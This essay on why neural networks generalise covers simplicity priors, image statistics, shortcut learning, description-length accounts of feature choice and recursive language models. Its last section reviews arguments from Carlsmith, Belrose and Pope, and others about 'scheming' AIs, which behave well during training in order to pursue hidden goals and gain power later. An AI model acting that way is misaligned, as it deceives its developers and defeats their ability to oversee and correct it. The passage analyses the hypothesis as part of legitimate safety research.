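One reason to expect real data to be simple is that the processes that produce them obey simple laws. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) start by noting that a greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for recognising cats would need a separate entry for each form, which is more than any network could store.

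Lin and colleagues argue that physics removes most of these possibilities. They consider the formula for −ln p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the probability of an input x given its class y. In physics, the corresponding formulas are usually polynomials of degree two to four. Influences are also mostly local, and the same laws apply everywhere. Suppose x is a series of n air pressures from a microphone. These assumptions reduce the number of adjustable constants as follows:

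| Assumptions | Constants for n readings | Constants for 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| degree at most two | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| and only neighbouring readings interact | 2n | 2,000 |
| and the same rule applies at all times | 3 | 3 |

Much data also arises in stages. In a simplified example, one bit decides between a cat and a dog, further choices set the animal's colour and posture, and the laws of optics turn the result into an image. Each stage has a fairly short description, so the whole process does too. A deep network could work backwards through the stages, with different layers undoing different stages.

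Lin and colleagues warn that these simplifications may not hold for the data we observe. If we leave out some of the variables, or see only complicated functions of them, "the result will generally be a mess". They also study which functions a network of reasonable size can represent, not which ones training will find. As with sparse parities, a rule can have a short description and still be one that training almost never finds. A cipher with a secret 128-bit key is an extreme case, since it is designed to keep people from finding the rule. For training to succeed, the data must have a short description and also be simple in a way that a network can discover.

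Batterman and Woodward doubt that the argument carries over from physics to photographs. The functions that distinguish dogs from cats may be complicated even if the underlying laws are simple. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) similarly argues that the structure of a function depends on the task as well as on the images. It also suggests that local structure may come from us. If our brain cells connect mainly to their neighbours, our brains may have to analyse the world in local steps, and we may then set tasks that suit such analysis.

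### What photographs have in common

Batterman and Woodward prefer to start from measured properties of images. In the 1990s, Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how much the brightness varied at each spatial frequency k, which is high for fine detail and low for broad shapes. The power followed the law

S(k) = A / k^(2 − η), with η = 0.19

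so doubling the frequency divided the power by about 3.5 at every scale. After they averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, the contrast had the same distribution as before, once rescaled to the same spread. Reducing every image to pure black and white changed η only from 0.19 to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the law with a model in which an image consists of randomly scattered, overlapping shapes, each a single shade of grey. Two nearby points probably lie on the same shape and have the same brightness, while points on different shapes have unrelated brightnesses. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a power law, so do the correlations between pixels. The pattern therefore comes from separate objects of many sizes at many distances, and it can be measured without a neural network.

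Noam Levi and Yaron Oz later found similar power laws in standard training sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they also found them in artificial Gaussian data with matching correlations, so the power laws cannot be what distinguishes images of dogs from images of cats. Batterman and Woodward argue that classification requires relations among three or more pixels. They illustrated this with black-and-white MNIST digits, calculating how often two pixels a fixed distance apart were both white, and how often three pixels in a fixed arrangement were all white. In their plots, the three-pixel frequencies differed more clearly between digits such as 4 and 7 than the two-pixel frequencies did. They do not report how accurately a classifier could tell digits apart using these frequencies.

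This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on any network's success, but most of it concerns the images and not their labels. The random-label experiment left every photograph unchanged, so all the power laws still held, yet the networks learned nothing that helped on the test. The short-description account requires a simple relation between images and labels. The three-pixel patterns come closer to showing one, because Batterman and Woodward calculated them separately for each digit.

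They conclude more broadly that no ordering of hypotheses from simple to complex is right for every kind of data, and that a preference for simplicity works when it encodes facts about the subject. As evidence, they note that on tabular data, which lacks the smoothness of images, networks do worse than methods based on decision trees. They rely mainly on studies from 2022, and the comparison may not hold for newer networks. Even if it does, it is compatible with the results of Goldblum and colleagues. A general preference for simplicity may be enough to predict much better than chance on tabular data, while matching the best method requires a bias that suits such data.

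### Simple worlds and tidy data sets

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap they identify. The boldest is to say that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes that we accept as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the success of machine learning may be evidence for a simple world, but that we cannot then use a simple world to explain that success. This is too strict, since a hypothesis can explain the evidence that supports it. But the hypothesis also needs other evidence, and "the world is simple" is too vague to test. The claim that photographs show separate objects at many scales is much easier to check.

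Another possibility is that people make the data simple. They decide what to record, standardise the measurements and sort the results into categories they find useful. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with familiar names, and few photographs show something halfway between a cat and a dog. These choices can leave patterns that a network can find, even if nobody adds them deliberately. Sterkenburg and colleagues don't measure how much this process contributes, and they expect its contribution to vary. People who assemble text from the internet, for example, deliberately shape little of it.

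If people also select the networks, as Teney and colleagues suggest, a good match between problem and network is less surprising than a match between an arbitrary problem and an arbitrary learner would be. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because there must have been some learnable problems to select.

The remaining option is to give up on a single principle and ask which assumptions hold for which data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this something of a retreat, because it gives up the generality of the classical theory. But it lets researchers test each assumption separately. For example, Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels in images, which kept all the information and all the labels but removed the convolutional network's advantage in description length. For that network, at least, the labelling rule was short partly because of a specific fact about photographs, that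 nearby pixels are related.

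## When does a preference for simplicity lead to wrong answers?

Many of the regularities that make a labelling rule short hold only in one dataset, unlike the relation between nearby pixels, which holds in almost every photograph. The generalisation guarantee for short rules covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on colour is right about most photographs but wrong about polar bears, while a more complex rule based on shape could be right about almost all photographs. Suppose there are 10,000 training photographs with no polar bears, and that the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule 5,000. Both rules fit the training photographs perfectly. With 95% confidence, the bound limits the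 true error to 0.7% for the colour rule and 35% for the shape rule. Both limits hold for new photographs from the same source, but the colour rule gets every bear wrong in photographs from the Arctic. Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut.

### Ignoring the other features

Shah and colleagues built data sets in which they could measure exactly how simple each feature was. They counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best possible use of the feature. For their simplest feature, one class has values above 0.1 and the other below −0.1, so a boundary with one piece separates them. For a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

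One data set had 50 features. One was of the simplest kind and the other 49 were 5-slabs, and each feature alone was enough to classify every example correctly. To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slabs together changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence. The result was the same with 249 slabs and a network of 2,000 hidden units. When the simple feature was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they were able to learn the slabs.

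The researchers also made images by joining a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired 0s with cars, and the other paired 1s with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. A small change to the digit is therefore enough to change such a network's answer. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately altered examples solved the problem.

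Shah and colleagues prove that gradient descent can train a ReLU network with one hidden layer to use a one-cut feature while barely changing the network's weights on a 3-slab feature. This holds even if the one-cut feature separates the classes by a much smaller margin. The result is compatible with the theorems about wide margins, which describe the end of very long training, because it covers a fixed number of steps.

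These data sets are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers use such data because there is no general definition of a feature, and it provides one for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. A model can do worse on one group than another if that group's examples are more complex for the model, even when the training data are balanced.

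### When is a better rule worth its bits?

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats the choice between a shortcut and a better rule as a trade between two kinds of bits. An ideal two-part code picks the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the rule and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule needs compared with the best possible predictions.

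Suppose the task is to sort photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. A shortcut looks only at the background. A better rule looks at the bird. A third rule also works out from small details where each photograph was taken, and uses the fact that some sites have mostly water birds. With invented lengths, the totals are:

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Extra bits per label | Total, 1,000 images | Total, 100,000 images | Total, 1,000,000 images |
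|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 200 | 0.30 | **500** | 30,200 | 300,200 |
| Bird | 3,200 | 0.10 | 3,300 | **13,200** | 103,200 |
| Bird and site | 43,200 | 0 | 43,200 | 43,200 | **43,200** |

The bird rule takes 3,000 more bits than the background rule but saves 0.2 bits per label, so it becomes the better choice at 15,000 images. The third rule becomes the best choice at 400,000. At new sites, the background rule may fail because the backgrounds have changed, and the third rule may fail because it depends on the old sites. More data therefore makes the classifier more reliable at new sites at first, but can later make it less reliable there.

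Earlier training on other data could make the first switch come sooner. If a network already had most of what it needs to recognise birds, the bird rule might take only 500 further bits, and the switch would come at 1,500 images. But if the shortcut fits as well as the better rule, switching saves no bits, and no amount of data will cause it. The digits in the joined digits and photographs were a shortcut of this kind.

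The paper tests the account on coloured handwritten digits, which networks must classify as smaller or greater than 5. In one set-up, colour was the shortcut. In another, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label well but were harder to learn, because there were many patterns to memorise. The researchers calculated the training set sizes at which the total code lengths crossed, and these had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another. Weakening the link between colour and label made networks switch with less training data, and adding watermark patterns made them switch with more. The networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal code switches all at once.

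The description lengths in this test again come from how quickly networks learn each feature. Counting bits in an ordinary code can give a different answer, as another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows. They made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that using it alone gives 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that are always right. The networks still used only the simple feature. They fitted 98% to almost 100% of the training examples but scored only about 95% on the test, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature gets wrong.

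A 7-slab rule needs five more cuts than the simple one, or about 80 extra bits at 16 bits per cut. Listing the labels that the simple feature leaves undecided takes one bit for each uninformative example, or 0.1 bits per example overall. The slab rule therefore gives the shorter total description beyond about 800 examples. Shah and colleagues used enough examples for networks to learn the slabs perfectly when trained on them alone, which almost certainly means many more than 800. An ideal two-part code would have used the slab rule. The networks relied on the simple feature instead because gradient descent favours features that it can learn quickly, which do not always give the shortest description.

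### Tasks that suit less smooth functions

The activation function, the curve that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output, affects how complex a network's functions tend to be. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let training choose this curve to look for tasks where the usual bias towards simplicity is too strong. They described the curve with about 50 adjustable points. They trained a network with the curve fixed, adjusted the curve to lower the error on held-out examples, and repeated both steps with new random weights and new splits of the data.

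On four standard image datasets, the learned curves were hardly better than ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the search ended close to GeLU, a smoothed version already widely used. The learned curves did clearly better when the networks had to output the class as a number, such as the value of a digit, instead of choosing among ten classes. In these tasks, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

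On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions did about as well. Learning a separate activation function for each column worked best and sometimes beat the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks were already close to it on some of them. On modular arithmetic, a single activation function learned from 22 tasks together gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

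Teney and colleagues measure complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. Functions with sudden jumps or repeating patterns are complex by this measure, but many of them have short descriptions. For example, adding the numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 27 takes one line of code, and checking whether a day is a Sunday takes a single test on one column. The results are therefore good evidence that a bias towards smooth functions can be too strong, but they don't show that a preference for short descriptions would have been too strong.

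On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same level of complexity, so complexity alone did not determine accuracy. All the experiments used small, plain networks, and larger architectures may already correct some of these problems.

Teney and colleagues also tried images that combined digits and photographs, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. Replacing the ReLU with a curve chosen for the photographs shifted the network towards them, but choosing that curve required validation images in which the digits were uninformative, so someone had to know which feature would remain reliable. Even with this curve, the network came to rely mainly on the digits, the simpler feature, if training went on long enough.

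### What description length can say about new situations

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, by Yang and colleagues, studies a case where we know in advance which information should matter. A chain-of-thought language model writes its intermediate steps into one growing text and reads all of it at every step. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. A chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one with only a constant factor more weights, so the two have nearly the same guarantees for new problems from the same source as the training data.

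They differ on new kinds of problems. A recursive model gives the same answer to a subproblem wherever it appears, because its input excludes the surrounding text. If it solved a subproblem correctly in training, it will also solve it inside a longer or differently arranged problem. This holds wherever the new problems come from, but it doesn't cover new subproblems.

Yang and colleagues prove that a description can also be too short. Suppose a chain-of-thought rule fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Then it gets at least one training subproblem right in its original context but wrong when the surrounding text is removed. Otherwise, the same rule would fit the training data by reading only the current subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that all such rules are longer.

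The test used six-layer transformers on arithmetic expressions. The worked solutions in training were at most 595 tokens long, and both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to that length. On solutions 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the recursive model still got 99.3% right, while the chain-of-thought model got 24.5%. Beyond five times that length, the recursive model fell to 76.4%, partly because some subproblems had become longer than any in training.

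The researchers tested whether shortcuts were responsible by planting some in the training data. In one case, a number elsewhere in the text always equalled the answer during training. When they broke that link, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, and 92.7% of its answers copied the planted number. The recursive model, which had no access to the number, got 87.3% right. Across six such tests, the chain-of-thought model scored at most 15% once the shortcut failed, while the recursive model scored at least 86%.

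The theorem therefore predicts a failure outside the training distribution from description length. This prediction is possible only because the designers knew that each answer depends only on the subproblem. For most photographs and texts, nobody can specify the irrelevant information that precisely.

### Does simplicity predict an AI's goals?

A dispute about future AI systems involves the same problem, that different rules can agree throughout training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme. During training, a schemer could behave just like an AI with the intended goals, so predictions about which one training will produce have to be based on inductive bias.

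One argument for expecting schemers is that a great many goals could lead an AI to behave well for now and pursue them later, while an AI that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A related argument, based on simplicity, is that with so many goals suitable for a schemer, training can settle on a very simple one.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same kind of counting would show that networks always overfit. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually generalise. They conclude that we cannot treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

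In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes replies that counting does not predict overfitting if one counts the right things. A short specification leaves the remaining bits free, so more complete settings match it than match a long one. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions, as the function prior does. This defends counting in general, but it doesn't show that counting would favour schemers. Carlsmith relies more on a looser argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. He concludes that the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

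*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is one third if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, one half if we choose a point along a radius, and one quarter if we choose the chord's midpoint. We can likewise count goals in many ways. The post still treats counting as some evidence. One commenter goes further and argues that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any measure that does not build them in.

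The argument that training favours schemers because they can have simpler goals depends on what "simpler" means. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith distinguishes between the length of a program that does what the network does and the number of weights the network uses to do it. He sets aside a third sense, in which "simpler" just means "more probable", because it makes the argument circular. Belrose and Pope raise a similar objection.

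Carlsmith then estimates how many weights a simpler goal could save. A capable AI has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goals are, so a goal only has to point to one of them. Picking one concept out of 2⁵⁰ takes 50 bits. At one weight per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight network. Carlsmith concludes that the advantage may be very small.

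A 50-bit difference in the length of a goal's description is small as a share of the network's capacity, but under a prior in which every extra bit halves the probability, it makes the longer goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Carlsmith does not assume that training follows such a prior, and the evidence for one comes mostly from small networks computing Boolean functions. If the prior did apply, other small differences in description length would matter just as much. A schemer also has to work out when to behave well and when to stop, and if that took 50 extra bits, it would cancel the advantage of a simpler goal. Byrnes notes that deception takes more computation than honesty, so a measure that included computing time would count against schemers, though perhaps only slightly. None of these figures comes from measurements of a trained network, so it remains uncertain whether simplicity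 favours schemers.
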